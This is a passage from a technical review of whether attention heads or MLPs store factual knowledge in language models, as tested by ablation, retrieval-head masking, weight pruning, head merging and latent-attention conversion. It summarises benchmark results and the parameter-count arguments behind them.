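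The 42-point fall could mean that the attention layers stored facts, that the model needed them to read the options, or both. Without attention, Jamba also failed completely at finding a sentence hidden in a long text, even when the prompt repeated the text and the question. A model that can't find a sentence in its prompt probably can't match an option to its letter either, and that failure alone would bring MMLU down to guessing. In that case, the score wouldn't show whether the facts survived. The GLUE results rule out a general collapse of language ability, but GLUE doesn't test facts.

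The model with five heads per layer could still find the hidden sentence, so its MMLU score is a better measure of its factual knowledge. However, Michalak and Abreu chose the heads separately for each text, so a head that was off for one question could be on for another, and a fact stored in it could still contribute to the score. The result doesn't show that five fixed heads per layer would be enough.

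Bick and colleagues made part of the missing comparison in another hybrid, Zamba2-7B. They stopped nine attention heads from reading earlier tokens at the last position, but left them working at all other positions. MMLU fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while the average on the knowledge-focused tests stayed at 70%. This is good evidence that MMLU depended on what those heads delivered to the last position, but weaker evidence about factual knowledge, because the probability of a whole answer depends on several positions and the intervention changed only one.

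They also tried restoring attention after removing it. They trained recurrent layers to imitate each layer of Llama 3.1 8B separately and assembled them into a new model. It scored 64% on the knowledge-focused tests, against 69% for the original, but only 33% on MMLU, against 67%. Restoring one aggregate head raised MMLU to 44%, and adding a second from the same layer raised it to 50%. The recurrent model probably already had much of the knowledge for these questions, because the two heads' role in the dictionary task makes it unlikely that the gains came mainly from knowledge stored in the heads.

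In a follow-up, *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) replaced all 512 attention heads of Llama 3.2 1B with recurrent ones, kept the MLPs, and trained the resulting model to imitate the original. The new model matched the original on the knowledge-focused tests but reached only 49% of the original's average on tests that rely heavily on the prompt. Keeping the ten most important attention heads raised that figure to 95%. On MMLU, the original scored 46.0%, the model without attention 39.2% and the one with ten heads 42.1%. The knowledge-focused tests therefore did not require the original attention weights after retraining, but the retraining could have taught the new heads or the MLPs any facts that the old heads had stored.

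### Masking the heads that copy from the prompt

Free recall avoids the problem of letters. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that copy information from long prompts. They hid a sentence in an unrelated text and asked the model to repeat it. They counted a head as copying a token if it attended most strongly to that token in the hidden sentence while the model generated the same token. A head's retrieval score is the share of the sentence's tokens that it copies. In the models they studied, only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, and they call these retrieval heads.

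Setting the output of these heads to zero in Mistral 7B severely damaged answers to questions about recent news articles in the prompt, but had little effect on MMLU when the model answered without writing out its reasoning. This appears to conflict with the collapse that Bick and colleagues observed. The two groups used different models and also selected heads differently. A head that gets the answer letter B from a line break isn't copying the token it attends to, so the retrieval score could miss it. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) likewise points out that the score can overlook heads that retrieve by meaning.

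*DeCoRe* (Gema, Jin and colleagues, 2024) masked retrieval heads in Llama 3 8B and compared closed-book answers with answers drawn from the prompt. It used Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, with and without a supporting document. In the NQ-Swap variant, a false answer replaces the true one in the document, so the model has to answer from the document instead of from memory. PopQA asks about less well-known people and things. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and those for random heads are averages over several draws.

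| Heads masked | NQ-Swap | Natural Questions, with document | Natural Questions, closed-book | TriviaQA, closed-book | PopQA, closed-book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6 | 69.7 | 29.0 | 56.6 | 26.6 |
| 10 retrieval heads | 42.9 | 64.3 | 28.8 | 55.8 | 25.8 |
| 10 random heads | 61.4 | 69.5 | 29.3 | 56.2 | 26.0 |
| 100 retrieval heads | 39.0 | 56.6 | 26.3 | 52.6 | 23.3 |
| 100 random heads | 54.7 | 66.5 | 24.0 | 47.0 | 24.1 |

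Masking ten retrieval heads lowered the score by almost 18 points on NQ-Swap but by less than one point on each closed-book test, so these heads matter far more for using the prompt than for recalling facts. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) reports a similar dependence on retrieval heads in a model that reads images as well as text. Masking them lowered its score on questions about long documents from 48.2% to 5.7%, while masking random heads lowered it to 32.2%.

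Masking 100 random heads in Llama, about a tenth of the total, lowered the closed-book TriviaQA score by almost ten points, more than masking 100 retrieval heads did. The standard deviation across random draws was about five points, so the difference between random and retrieval heads is uncertain. Gema and colleagues take the similar decline under both kinds of masking as support for the view that MLPs handle most factual recall. But the decline also means that heads which rarely copy from the prompt contribute to closed-book answers, though masking can't show whether they store facts or only route them.

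### Interpreting a fall or a stable score

The colour questions are a simple way to check whether a lower MMLU score after compression reflects lost facts. If the compressed model still outputs "yellow" for the colour of corn but no longer picks the right letter, it has lost some ability to process the options, and its MMLU score will understate the factual knowledge it retains. Scoring the text of the answers, or asking the questions without options, would then give a better estimate of that knowledge.

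A stable MMLU score can be misleading too. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) reports that language models often choose the right answer when shown only the options. The paper found no strong evidence that the models had memorised the tests. The models may have exploited patterns among the options, such as one even number among three odd ones, or worked out what the question probably was. A compressed model could keep using such clues to answer a question after losing the fact it was meant to test.

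The loss of rare facts is easy to miss, even in a free-recall test. If 50 of 1,000 questions concern rare facts and compression erases all 50 facts, the score falls by at most five percentage points. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing would recover about a quarter of those answers, so the score would fall by less than four points.

When heads are masked in Llama 3 8B, the loss on one set of facts can be a poor predictor of the loss on another. Masking 100 retrieval heads removed 7% of the model's TriviaQA score but 13% of its PopQA score. Masking 100 random heads instead removed 17% of the TriviaQA score and 10% of the PopQA score. Rare facts are therefore not always lost first, but a stable score on common facts can't show that rare ones survived.

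## Zeroing weights in attention compared with zeroing weights in MLPs

Weight pruning sets some of the weights in a layer's matrices to zero, whereas masking a head or deleting a layer removes everything it does. Experimenters can prune attention layers and MLPs in the same way, which allows a closer comparison between the two. Sparsity is the share of weights set to zero. Most methods in this section are one-shot, which means they prune a trained model without retraining it.

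### How one-shot pruning works

Magnitude pruning zeroes the weights closest to zero. It ignores the size of the inputs, even though a weight of 0.3 on an input of 10 adds more to the output than a weight of 1 on an input of 1. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Wanda, which instead ranks weights by their magnitude times the typical size of their input.

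SparseGPT also adjusts the weights that remain. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, run sample text through the model and look for a sparse version of each matrix that gives nearly the same outputs on that text. Let the columns of $X$ be the inputs to a matrix, let $H = XX^\top$, and let $w$ be the weights that feed one output. If weight $m$ goes to zero, the best change to $w$ and the squared error that remains are

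$$\delta = -\frac{w_m}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}}\, H^{-1}_{:,m}, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{w_m^2}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}} .$$

Suppose two inputs have weights 1 and 0.3, and $H$ has 1 on its diagonal and 0.8 off it. Zeroing the 0.3 alone gives a squared error of 0.09. Also raising the other weight to 1.24 reduces the error to 0.032, because the two inputs tend to rise and fall together, so one can partly replace the other. To save time, SparseGPT goes through a matrix column by column and adjusts only the columns it has not yet reached.

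How much accuracy survives pruning depends heavily on the method. In OPT-175B, magnitude pruning preserved accuracy only up to 10% sparsity and failed completely beyond 30%, whereas SparseGPT reached 60% with little loss. A sharp drop in accuracy after magnitude pruning may therefore reflect the method more than what the weights stored.

In a head of width 128, each entry of $W_{OV}$ is a sum of 128 products, each of one weight from $W_V$ and one from $W_O$. If half the weights in both matrices were set to zero at random, about 32 of the 128 products would remain, so most entries of $W_{OV}$ would change but few would be zero. Doing the same to $W_Q$ and $W_K$ would shrink the attention scores to about a quarter on average. Suppose a head scored two positions at 6 and 3, which gives the first 95% of the attention. The scores would fall to 1.5 and 0.75, and the first position would get only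 68%. Wanda and SparseGPT do less damage because they choose which weights to remove much better than chance.

A rough calculation for the linear associative memory described earlier shows that zeroing a random share $s$ of the weights lowers the right answer's score from 1 to about $1-s$, and the standard deviation of the wrong answers' scores from $\sqrt{n}/d$ to $\sqrt{n(1-s)}/d$. The right answer's lead relative to that noise shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-s}$, so the number of pairs the matrix can hold falls roughly in proportion to the weights that are left. A matrix filled to well under half its capacity could therefore lose half its weights and still return nearly every pair, which is another reason to doubt that compressing a store must destroy many of its facts.

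### Facts disappear before in-context abilities

Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, used SparseGPT to prune attention and MLPs together in two OPT and two LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion weights. They compared questions that require stored facts with tasks solvable from the prompt. In one of the prompt tasks, as in NQ-Swap, the prompt includes a document that gives a false answer. In others, the prompt lists 32 labeled rows of numbers, and the model has to work out the rule and label a new row. For each task, they recorded the highest sparsity at which the four models' average accuracy stayed within 5% of the original.

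| Task | Information in the prompt | Sparsity tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | None | 30% |
| WebQuestions | None | 40% |
| TriviaQA, shorter documents | Supporting document | 50% |
| Natural Questions | Supporting document | 60% |
| DisentQA | Document with a false answer | 70% |
| Linear classification | 32 labelled examples | 60% |
| Small neural network | 32 labelled examples | 60% |
| Decision tree | 32 labelled examples | 70% |

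General damage to the models does not explain this pattern. At 30% sparsity, when the models were beginning to lose facts, LLaMA-13B's perplexity on web text had risen only from 6.6 to 6.8. At 60%, it had reached 10.0, but the models could still use information from their prompts.

The 5% criterion somewhat favours the classification tasks. Guessing scores 50% on linear classification but almost nothing on open trivia questions. A model that started at 80% on linear classification could lose four points and still pass, although those four points would be 13% of its lead over guessing. The size of the gap also depends on the method and the model. With Wanda, the limits were 30% for closed-book TriviaQA, 40% with documents and 50% for linear classification. In Pythia-12B pruned with SparseGPT, they were 20%, 30% and 50%.

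Smaller models that had never been pruned showed the same contrast. Going from the 30B to the 13B OPT model lowered closed-book accuracy by more than 5%, while a 6.7B model could replace the 30B model on questions that came with documents. Jin and colleagues suggest that storing facts requires weights in proportion to the number of facts, whereas a small, general mechanism may be enough to learn from a prompt. These results are for whole models and do not show which layers had stored the lost facts.

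### Equal percentages are unequal cuts

Jin and colleagues pruned either the attention or the MLPs of LLaMA-13B. At 60% sparsity, pruning the MLPs reduced closed-book TriviaQA accuracy by 14% more than pruning attention did, though they don't specify whether this means percentage points. On linear classification, the two kinds of pruning did about equal damage. Jin and colleagues conclude that MLPs matter more than attention for recalling facts, and that the two matter about equally for learning from a prompt.

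But the MLPs had about twice as many weights to zero. LLaMA-13B has a residual stream of width 5,120, and its heads do not share keys and values, so the attention in each layer has $4 \times 5{,}120^2$ weights, or 105 million. The three MLP matrices in each layer, each 5,120 by 13,824, have 212 million in total.

| | Attention | MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in all 40 layers | 4.19 billion | 8.49 billion |
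| Zeroed at 30% sparsity | 1.26 billion | 2.55 billion |
| Zeroed at 60% sparsity | 2.52 billion | 5.10 billion |

At 60%, the MLPs lost twice as many weights as attention. If every weight held the same amount of factual information, as Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits per weight would suggest, pruning the MLPs would still have destroyed twice as much of it. The greater loss on TriviaQA therefore doesn't by itself show that an MLP weight stores more factual information than an attention weight.

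A comparison that removed equal numbers of weights would prune 60% of the attention weights or 30% of the MLP weights. When Jin and colleagues pruned 30% of the weights in both attention and the MLPs, the four models lost no more than about 5% of their TriviaQA accuracy on average. Pruning 30% of the MLP weights alone would probably reduce accuracy by no more than that. If pruning 60% of the attention weights reduced LLaMA-13B's accuracy by more, attention would matter more than the MLPs for recall, weight for weight.

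The result on linear classification doesn't settle the question either. Pruning both kinds of layer to 60% barely affected that task on average, so pruning either kind alone to 60% should do little damage. Any difference in importance would appear only at higher sparsities, where so much of the model is gone that the cause of the difference would be hard to identify.

### A study that partly disagrees

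In *The Cost of Compression*, Namburi, Sreedhar and colleagues (2023) also pruned attention and MLPs separately, but they used magnitude pruning and tested more kinds of model. Encoder models, such as BERT, read a whole sentence at once and fill in missing words. They tested these on LAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences, most of which test facts such as the city where a composer was born. At 30% to 50% sparsity, pruning attention hurt the encoders less than pruning the MLPs did. Pruning attention hurt more in decoder models, which generate text from left to right, and in models that combine an encoder with a decoder.

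Weight counts could explain the encoder result, since BERT-base has 64 million MLP weights and only 21 million attention weights. They make the decoder result more surprising, because zeroing attention weights did more damage even though half as many were zeroed. Vicuna-7B, a decoder derived from LLaMA, has 4.33 billion MLP weights and 2.15 billion attention weights. Namburi and colleagues suspect that the MLPs had more weights than necessary.

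However, Namburi and colleagues did not test the decoders on LAMA. They averaged three other tests:

- BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage in the prompt.
- PIQA asks which of two methods would work for an everyday task.
- Winogrande asks what a pronoun refers to, as in a sentence about a trophy that doesn't fit into a suitcase because "its too small".

None of them requires the model to produce a fact such as a name or a date from memory. The separate scores are available for models that Namburi and colleagues also quantized, meaning that they rounded the numbers in the chosen layers to 8 bits. For Vicuna-7B, the accuracies in per cent were:

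| | BoolQ | PIQA | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 76.6 | 77.8 | 67.3 |
| Attention quantized | 76.5 | 76.7 | 67.8 |
| Attention quantized, 40% sparse | 55.6 | 74.2 | 63.0 |
| MLPs quantized | 54.4 | 65.6 | 58.3 |
| MLPs quantized, 40% sparse | 45.0 | 62.6 | 53.7 |
| Always giving the most common answer | 62.1 | 50.4 | 50.4 |

Quantizing attention changed little, so pruning caused most of the loss in the third row. Nearly three quarters of that loss was on BoolQ, where the model has to find the answer in a passage. A head that can no longer attend precisely would do badly at this even if every stored fact survived. The pruned model also scored below the 62.1% it could have got by always giving the same answer, so it may have become biased towards the less common answer. On PIQA and Winogrande, pruning attention reduced accuracy about as much as pruning the MLPs, although the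 models with quantized MLPs had less accuracy left to lose.

BERT-base gives a more relevant result because LAMA tests factual knowledge. On T-REx, the largest of LAMA's four sets, its accuracy was 30.3% before compression and 29.2% after 40% of its attention weights were set to zero and the rest were quantized. This is good evidence that a model can lose many attention weights and keep its factual knowledge, although only about 8 million weights were zeroed, equal to 13% of the number in the MLPs.

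### The effect of the pruning method

Magnitude pruning may also have exaggerated the importance of attention in the decoders. *Pruning as a Defense* (Gupta, Waghela and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of magnitude pruning in Pythia models. One method zeroed the same percentage of weights in every attention and MLP matrix. Another pruned only attention, choosing the smallest weights from all the attention matrices together. In Pythia-12B, averaged over 35% and 45% sparsity, perplexity rose from 7.4 to 8.1 when every matrix was pruned equally and to 10.8 when only attention was pruned.

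Pruning every matrix equally did less harm, even though it zeroed just as large a share of the attention weights and many MLP weights as well. The number of zeros can't explain this. The cause is probably how the zeros were spread, because a single threshold for all matrices can zero most of the weights in matrices where they happen to be small and leave other matrices almost untouched. Namburi and colleagues also call their pruning global, and if they used one threshold, this unevenness may have caused part of the damage from pruning attention. SparseGPT, which Jin and colleagues used, avoids the problem by pruning each matrix separately.

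In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, pruning only attention reduced verbatim memorisation the most, from 2.2% of passages to 0.8%, but the higher perplexity suggests that it also damaged the model more generally. They did not test pruning only the MLPs.

Whether compressing attention or the MLPs does more damage differs between quantization and pruning. In almost all of Namburi and colleagues' models, quantizing attention did less damage than quantizing the MLPs. The main exception was ALBERT-large, which lost nearly all its accuracy on LAMA either way. Their method rounded the activations, the numbers passing through the layers, as well as the weights. With 8 bits, one step size has to cover the whole range, so if the activations run from −100 to 100, the steps are about 0.8 wide and every value between −0.4 and 0.4 becomes zero. Frantar and Alistarh note that very large language models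 have a few such extreme features. Rounding activations like these inside the MLPs could explain the damage without any loss of stored facts, so the result does not show that the MLPs held the knowledge.

Other results support this explanation. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding weights to 8 bits had almost no effect on the number of facts their models stored. *Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested factual recall in Llama 3 8B and two Qwen2.5 models after compressing them with standard quantization tools. The 8-bit versions made with two of these tools, GPTQ and BitsAndBytes, recalled facts about as well as the originals. The 4-bit versions recalled fewer, and the losses tended to be larger for relations that the original model had not fully mastered. Wang and colleagues quantized attention and MLPs together, so their results don't show which is more sensitive.

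### Current models

Pruning still easily damages free recall in newer models. Kodathala and Vunnam (2026), in *LLMs can Compress LLMs*, pruned Qwen3 8B to about 43% sparsity and asked it 20,358 trivia questions from FreebaseQA. The "4:8" method uses magnitude pruning to zero four of every eight consecutive weights. In the adaptive method, another language model decides step by step how much to prune from each matrix. The table also includes the smaller Qwen3 4B, at about 45% sparsity.

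| Model | Pruning | FreebaseQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | None | 50.6% | 77.4% |
| | 4:8 | 1.3% | 36.3% |
| | Adaptive | 25.2% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | None | 32.4% | 71.3% |
| | 4:8 | 0.5% | 29.2% |
| | Adaptive | 2.1% | 44.4% |

Kodathala and Vunnam applied adaptive pruning to attention and MLPs together, so they did not measure the effect of pruning each separately. After pruning, the 4B model kept about 42% of its MMLU score, corrected for guessing, but only 6% of its FreebaseQA score.

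*QK-Wanda* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026) pruned only query and key weights, in 15 models. With half of these weights set to zero, the average score on seven tests fell from 74.2% to 73.8% in Llama 3.1 70B and from 74.8% to 74.4% in Qwen2.5 72B. Queries and keys make up only 4% to 16% of the weights in these models, so few of each model's weights were zeroed. The pruning also left $W_V$ and $W_O$ unchanged, and these are the attention matrices most likely to store facts. Zeroing only those two would be a better test of whether attention stores facts.

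None of the seven tests requires free recall, and their average may not reflect serious damage. Ilin and Richtárik also pruned 80% of the query and key weights in Llama 3.1 70B with two methods. The resulting models had perplexities of 5.0 and 18.9, but their average scores were 66.6% and 65.9%, respectively.

Methods that automatically allocate zeros across matrices tend to spare parts of attention. In three models with about a billion weights or fewer, *PATCH* (2025) learned to remove weights mostly from the MLPs. Within attention, it pruned the query matrices most and left the key and value matrices largely intact. In Llama 2 70B, Ilin and Richtárik's method removed 53% of the query weights but 28% of the key weights. These models use grouped-query attention, so one zero in a key or value matrix affects several heads. That alone may make the value matrices worth keeping, whether or not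 they store facts.

*Probe Pruning* (2025) compared attention with MLPs, but it removed larger units than single weights. Cutting 20% of either had similar effects. At 60%, cutting attention did more harm, with a perplexity of 33.5 and a HellaSwag score of 42.2%, compared with 21.1 and 55.3% for cutting MLPs. Neither metric measures factual recall.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have pruned attention weights and MLP weights separately in a current model and then tested free recall. Jin's experiment on LLaMA-13B remains the closest, but it pruned equal percentages of attention and MLP weights rather than equal numbers.

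In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from the start with as few as one in a thousand weights nonzero, which made it much easier to trace how heads and MLPs work together. But they trained the models on Python code and tested them on tasks such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, so the results give no evidence about factual knowledge.

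## Merging heads, narrowing them and limiting where they look

Unlike pruning, reshaping makes a head's matrices smaller or shares them among heads. Some changes to a head's weights don't affect what the model computes, which helps explain what reshaping can and can't destroy.

### Changes that leave a head's output the same

A head's value and output matrices affect the model only through their product. If $A$ is any invertible matrix with $d_h$ rows and columns, then

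$$(W_V A)(A^{-1} W_O) = W_V W_O = W_{OV}.$$

Every entry of both matrices may change while the head's output stays the same, so a fact can't belong to particular entries of $W_V$, only to their product. The same cancellation makes pruning with a single magnitude threshold somewhat arbitrary. Multiplying $W_V$ by ten and dividing $W_O$ by ten doesn't change the model's output, but the threshold would then zero far more of $W_O$ and far less of $W_V$.

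The same trick works for query and key matrices, but many models rotate queries and keys according to their position in the text. In those models, $A$ has to be compatible with the rotation, which acts on pairs of coordinates, so there are far fewer choices of $A$.

These cancellations reduce the number of free parameters. The two factors of a rank-$r$ product hold $2dr$ weights. The $r^2$ entries of $A$ can vary without changing the product, so the product has only

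$$2dr - r^2$$

free parameters. At full rank, $r = d$, this gives $d^2$, the number of entries in a $d \times d$ matrix, as it should. For a head of width 128 in a stream of width 4,096, it removes 16,384 of 1,048,576 weights, or 1.6%.

The loss is larger when heads are wide. A layer with $H$ heads of width $d/H$, with no sharing and no rotation, has $4d^2$ weights however many heads it has. Each head contains two products, so the number of free parameters is

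$$2H\left(\frac{2d^2}{H} - \frac{d^2}{H^2}\right) = 4d^2 - \frac{2d^2}{H}.$$

That is $2d^2$ for one head, $3d^2$ for two and $3.94d^2$ for 32.

This count is right only if no other changes cancel out. *Generic Fibers and Functional Dimension of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) proves that, for typical weights, only changes of basis and reorderings of the heads cancel out. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) likewise finds that these changes account for all equivalent weights outside a negligible set. Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024), in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention*, had earlier computed the dimension for attention without the softmax normalisation, where doubling a head's QK product and halving its OV product also cancels out.

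Attention's free parameters seem to help a model memorise. *Generic Fibers and Functional Dimension of Multi-Head Attention* also reports an experiment that varied the number of heads while holding the number of weights fixed. The bits memorised per weight changed with the number of heads, but the bits per free parameter changed much less. This is compatible with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that loss depended almost entirely on total weights, because the two counts are nearly equal once a layer has several heads. Going from 8 heads to 16, for example, adds only 3% to the free parameters. The experiment doesn't show whether the free parameters store the data or only make it easier to retrieve.

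### Merging the keys and values of several heads

*GQA* (2023) converts a trained model to grouped-query attention by averaging the key matrices and the value matrices of the heads in each group, then continuing pretraining for a small fraction of the original steps. Averaging worked better than keeping one head's matrices or starting from random ones.

Averaging can do needless damage, however, because each head's basis is arbitrary. Suppose two heads are identical except that one has $W_V$ and $W_O$ where the other has $-W_V$ and $-W_O$. The minus signs cancel, so both heads produce the same output. But their value matrices average to zero, so the merged head would output zero.

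Jin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Align Attention Heads Before Merging Them*, reduced this damage in Llama 2 7B. They ran 128 texts of 2,048 tokens through the model and collected every head's keys and values. Most heads' vectors were almost orthogonal to other heads'. They then found the rotation that best matched each head to the others, and multiplied $W_V$ by it and $W_O$ by its inverse. This made the heads' vectors much more similar without changing the model's output. Finally, they grouped similar heads and gradually replaced each head's own matrices with a shared pair while training the model.

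With four sets of keys and values instead of 32, the retrained model averaged 77.0% on eight tests when the heads were merged directly, and 82.4% in the best version that aligned them first. Alignment raised the score by putting the heads in compatible bases before merging, without adding any knowledge. A drop after a crude merger is therefore poor evidence that the heads' weights held irreplaceable facts.

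Even a good merger limits what a layer can read. Klein, Kusch and colleagues (2026) work out these limits in *Tucker Attention* by stacking all the heads' QK products into one three-dimensional array and all their OV products into another. In Llama 3 8B, the eight shared value matrices have 128 columns each, so the 32 heads together can read at most 1,024 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions through their OV circuits. But each head keeps its own output matrix, so two heads that read the same value vector can still promote different answers. Compared with unshared heads of the same width, sharing cuts the layer's value and output weights, which may store facts, from 33.6 million to 21.0 million.

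### Compressing keys and values into one small vector

Latent attention stores a short vector for each token and expands it into the keys and values of all the heads. For the values,

$$c_j = x_j W^a, \qquad v_j^{(h)} = c_j W^b_h ,$$

where $W^a$ is common to all heads and $W^b_h$ belongs to head $h$. The model only needs to cache $c_j$. It can multiply $W^b_h$ into the head's output matrix in advance, so it never has to write out the full values. The same approach works for the keys, apart from a few dimensions that carry the rotation for position.

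Meng, Yao and Zhang (2025) prove in *TransMLA* that grouped-query attention is a special case of this design. If several heads share a key matrix, each can be given its own copy without changing the layer's output. The copies add no rank, so the enlarged matrix factors exactly into a compression and an expansion. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads but only four key heads of width 128, so a 512-entry vector is enough to rebuild all 28 copies of the keys. The rewritten model needs a cache of the same size. Further training can then make the copies differ, which grouped-query attention doesn't allow.

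Meng and colleagues trained only the key and value matrices, in both the original model and the rewritten one, on a set of instructions and answers. The rewritten model fitted the data better and did better on maths and code. It had 7.7 billion weights instead of 7.6 billion, but the extra weights alone don't seem to explain the gain, because a simpler initialisation of the same size raised accuracy on GSM8K only from 81.96% to 82.11%.

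### Converting Llama 3.1 8B, step by step

An exact rewriting saves no memory compared with grouped-query attention. To shrink the cache further, the conversion has to discard some of the rank of the key and value matrices. Zhou, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, did this to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which caches 1,024 numbers for keys and 1,024 for values per token in each layer. Their method has four steps:

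1. Run a small set of sample texts through the model and measure which directions in each layer's input are large and which tend to vary together. A matrix $C$ summarises this.
2. For each key or value matrix $W$, compute a singular value decomposition of $\sqrt{C}\,W$, which breaks it into a sum of rank-one pieces ordered by size, and keep the $r$ largest pieces.
3. Undo the multiplication by $\sqrt{C}$ and split the result into $W^a$ and $W^b$.
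4. Add a small channel for positional information and retrain the model.

The matrix $C$ matters because a large weight on a tiny input contributes little. Suppose a matrix multiplies one input, typically 10, by 1 and another, typically 0.1, by 5, so the outputs are 10 and 0.5. If only one weight can be kept, a decomposition of the weights alone would keep the 5 and lose the output of 10, while one that includes $C$ would keep the 1 and lose only 0.5.

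Before any retraining, the two approaches gave these accuracies in per cent:

| Rank kept, out of 1,024 | MMLU, weights alone | MMLU, with $C$ | ARC Easy, weights alone | ARC Easy, with $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 25.0 | 62.2 | 46.0 | 76.3 |
| 256 | 22.8 | 45.6 | 31.1 | 60.2 |
| 128 | 23.1 | 26.1 | 27.0 | 42.0 |
| 64 | 24.3 | 23.2 | 27.5 | 30.5 |

At rank 512, both versions of the model have lost half the rank of the same matrices, but one scores at chance on MMLU and the other answers most questions correctly. As with one-shot pruning, the choice of method can matter more than the size of the cut. At rank 128 and below, both versions score close to chance. The conversion narrows keys as well as values, so the model may have lost the ability to find the right words in the prompt, the associations between them, or both.

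Zhou and colleagues' scores for the intact model are an unreliable baseline. They list the intact model at 48.1% on MMLU, lower than the converted model without retraining, whereas Liu and Liu, and Bick and colleagues, measured 65% to 68% for Llama 3.1 8B. The converted model also outscored the intact one on HellaSwag, 74.0% to 60.2%. Some of the scores may come from different scoring rules.

In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues did the full conversion at rank 512, including the positional channel, and then retrained the model. Its MMLU score was 51.2% before retraining, 70.3% after one billion tokens and 71.6% after three billion. A version that started from a decomposition of the weights alone scored 27.9%, 50.6% and 61.1% at the same points.

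### What recovery after retraining can mean

A model that recovers its score after retraining may have kept its facts. Retraining may only have taught the damaged layers to read from the right positions and write at the right scale again. Or the model may have lost some facts and relearned them from the new text, or stored them in different weights, such as those of the MLPs. In the last two cases, the attention weights could have stored facts before the conversion, and the final score wouldn't show it.

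Jin, Song and colleagues retrained their merged Llama 2 models on the training questions of the same eight benchmarks they used for testing. The unmerged model averaged 85.5% after two passes through these questions, while the best model with half the key and value heads averaged 86.4% after five. Extra practice on similar questions is a more likely explanation for the higher score than an improvement in knowledge from removing heads.

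The evidence is better when a converted model is retrained on general text and compared with an unconverted one. In *Towards Economical Inference*, Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025) converted Llama 2 7B to latent attention and trained it on six billion tokens. They also report scores for an unconverted version, which differ slightly from the original model's, apparently because the unconverted version had the same extra training.

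| Llama 2 7B | Cache saved | MMLU | ARC | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 41.4 | 59.2 | 59.9 |
| Unconverted comparison | 0% | 41.6 | 60.9 | 60.2 |
| Latent attention | 68.8% | 41.4 | 59.5 | 59.5 |
| Latent attention | 81.3% | 40.9 | 59.7 | 59.6 |
| Latent attention | 87.5% | 40.4 | 59.3 | 59.0 |

Even with the smallest cache, the model scored only 1.2 points lower on MMLU than the comparison model, a loss of about 7% of the comparison model's lead over guessing. In the later version of *TransMLA*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) compressed the same model's cache by 93% and also needed six billion tokens to recover comparable scores. None of these scores comes from a test of free recall.

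The amount of retraining text limits how much the model could have relearned. Six billion tokens is 0.3% of the two trillion that Llama 2 7B was first trained on. If the mix of topics were the same, a fact that appeared 1,000 times in the original training would appear about three times in the retraining, and one that appeared 100,000 times would appear about 300. The models trained by Allen-Zhu and Li reached only half their eventual capacity after 100 exposures. A large pretrained model may learn faster, but relearning is still a better explanation for common facts, of which MMLU contains plenty, than for rare ones.

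Training a converted model to imitate an intact one can restore facts that are missing from the retraining text. Zhou's group and Jin and Song's group both trained the converted model to match the probabilities that an intact model gives to each possible next word. If the text contains "The capital of France is", the intact model supplies "Paris" even if the text never does.

To separate these explanations, an experimenter could teach the model invented facts before the conversion, then retrain the converted model on text that mentions neither their subjects nor their answers. Any invented facts the model recovered must have survived somewhere in it. Freezing the MLPs and embeddings during retraining would prevent facts from moving there. Meng's group trained only key and value matrices, but the exact rewriting had not damaged the model, so there was nothing to recover. The rescaling experiment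 by Liu and Liu remains a clearer case of survival, because eight scaling factors could not have stored relearned facts.

### Many narrow heads or a few wide ones

A model trained from scratch can have heads of any width. The usual rule, $d_h = d/H$, divides the model's width $d$ equally among $H$ heads, so adding heads makes each one narrower. For a text of $n$ tokens, a head computes an $n \times n$ table of scores whose rank can't exceed $d_h$, apart from the effects of positional encoding. Bhojanapalli and colleagues identified this as a low-rank bottleneck in 2020 and proposed choosing the head width in proportion to input length, regardless of the number of heads.

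The bottleneck limits which tables of scores a head can produce, but a narrow head can still single out one token. Two dimensions are enough if the keys of $n$ tokens are spaced evenly around a circle, because a query pointing in the direction of one key gives that token the highest score. Scaling up the scores then makes the softmax put nearly all its weight on that token. Finding the nearest match among arbitrary vectors is harder. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation of Parameters in Transformers*, cite a proof by Amsel and colleagues that one full-rank head can find it in texts of any length, while exponentially many low-rank heads are needed even for short texts.

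*Allocation of Parameters in Transformers* also derives a trade-off for a layer that has to combine earlier tokens in fixed proportions. A group of $H_m$ heads of width $d_m$ fetches each token, and the bound on its error contains the terms

$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{d_m}{d}} + \frac{1.3\, e^{0.02 m}}{H_m},$$

where $m$ is the number of the group and $d$ is here the size of the original token vector. The square root represents information that a narrow head can't carry, and it disappears once $d_m$ reaches $d$. The fraction represents how imprecisely a small group of heads picks out its position. One example asks the layer to add up the four previous tokens, each a vector of eight numbers, with a total budget of 256 for heads times width. The best allocation under the bound is four groups of eight heads, each eight wide. Narrower heads would lose part of each token, and wider heads would leave fewer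 of them to pick out its position.

The same work proves that, for long texts, narrowing the queries and keys often changes the attention weights very little. If the scores are bounded, the softmax becomes less sensitive to each score as the text gets longer. Later layers may therefore work with narrower heads. This result covers only the attention weights, and it doesn't show that the heads' value and output matrices could be equally narrow without losing associations.

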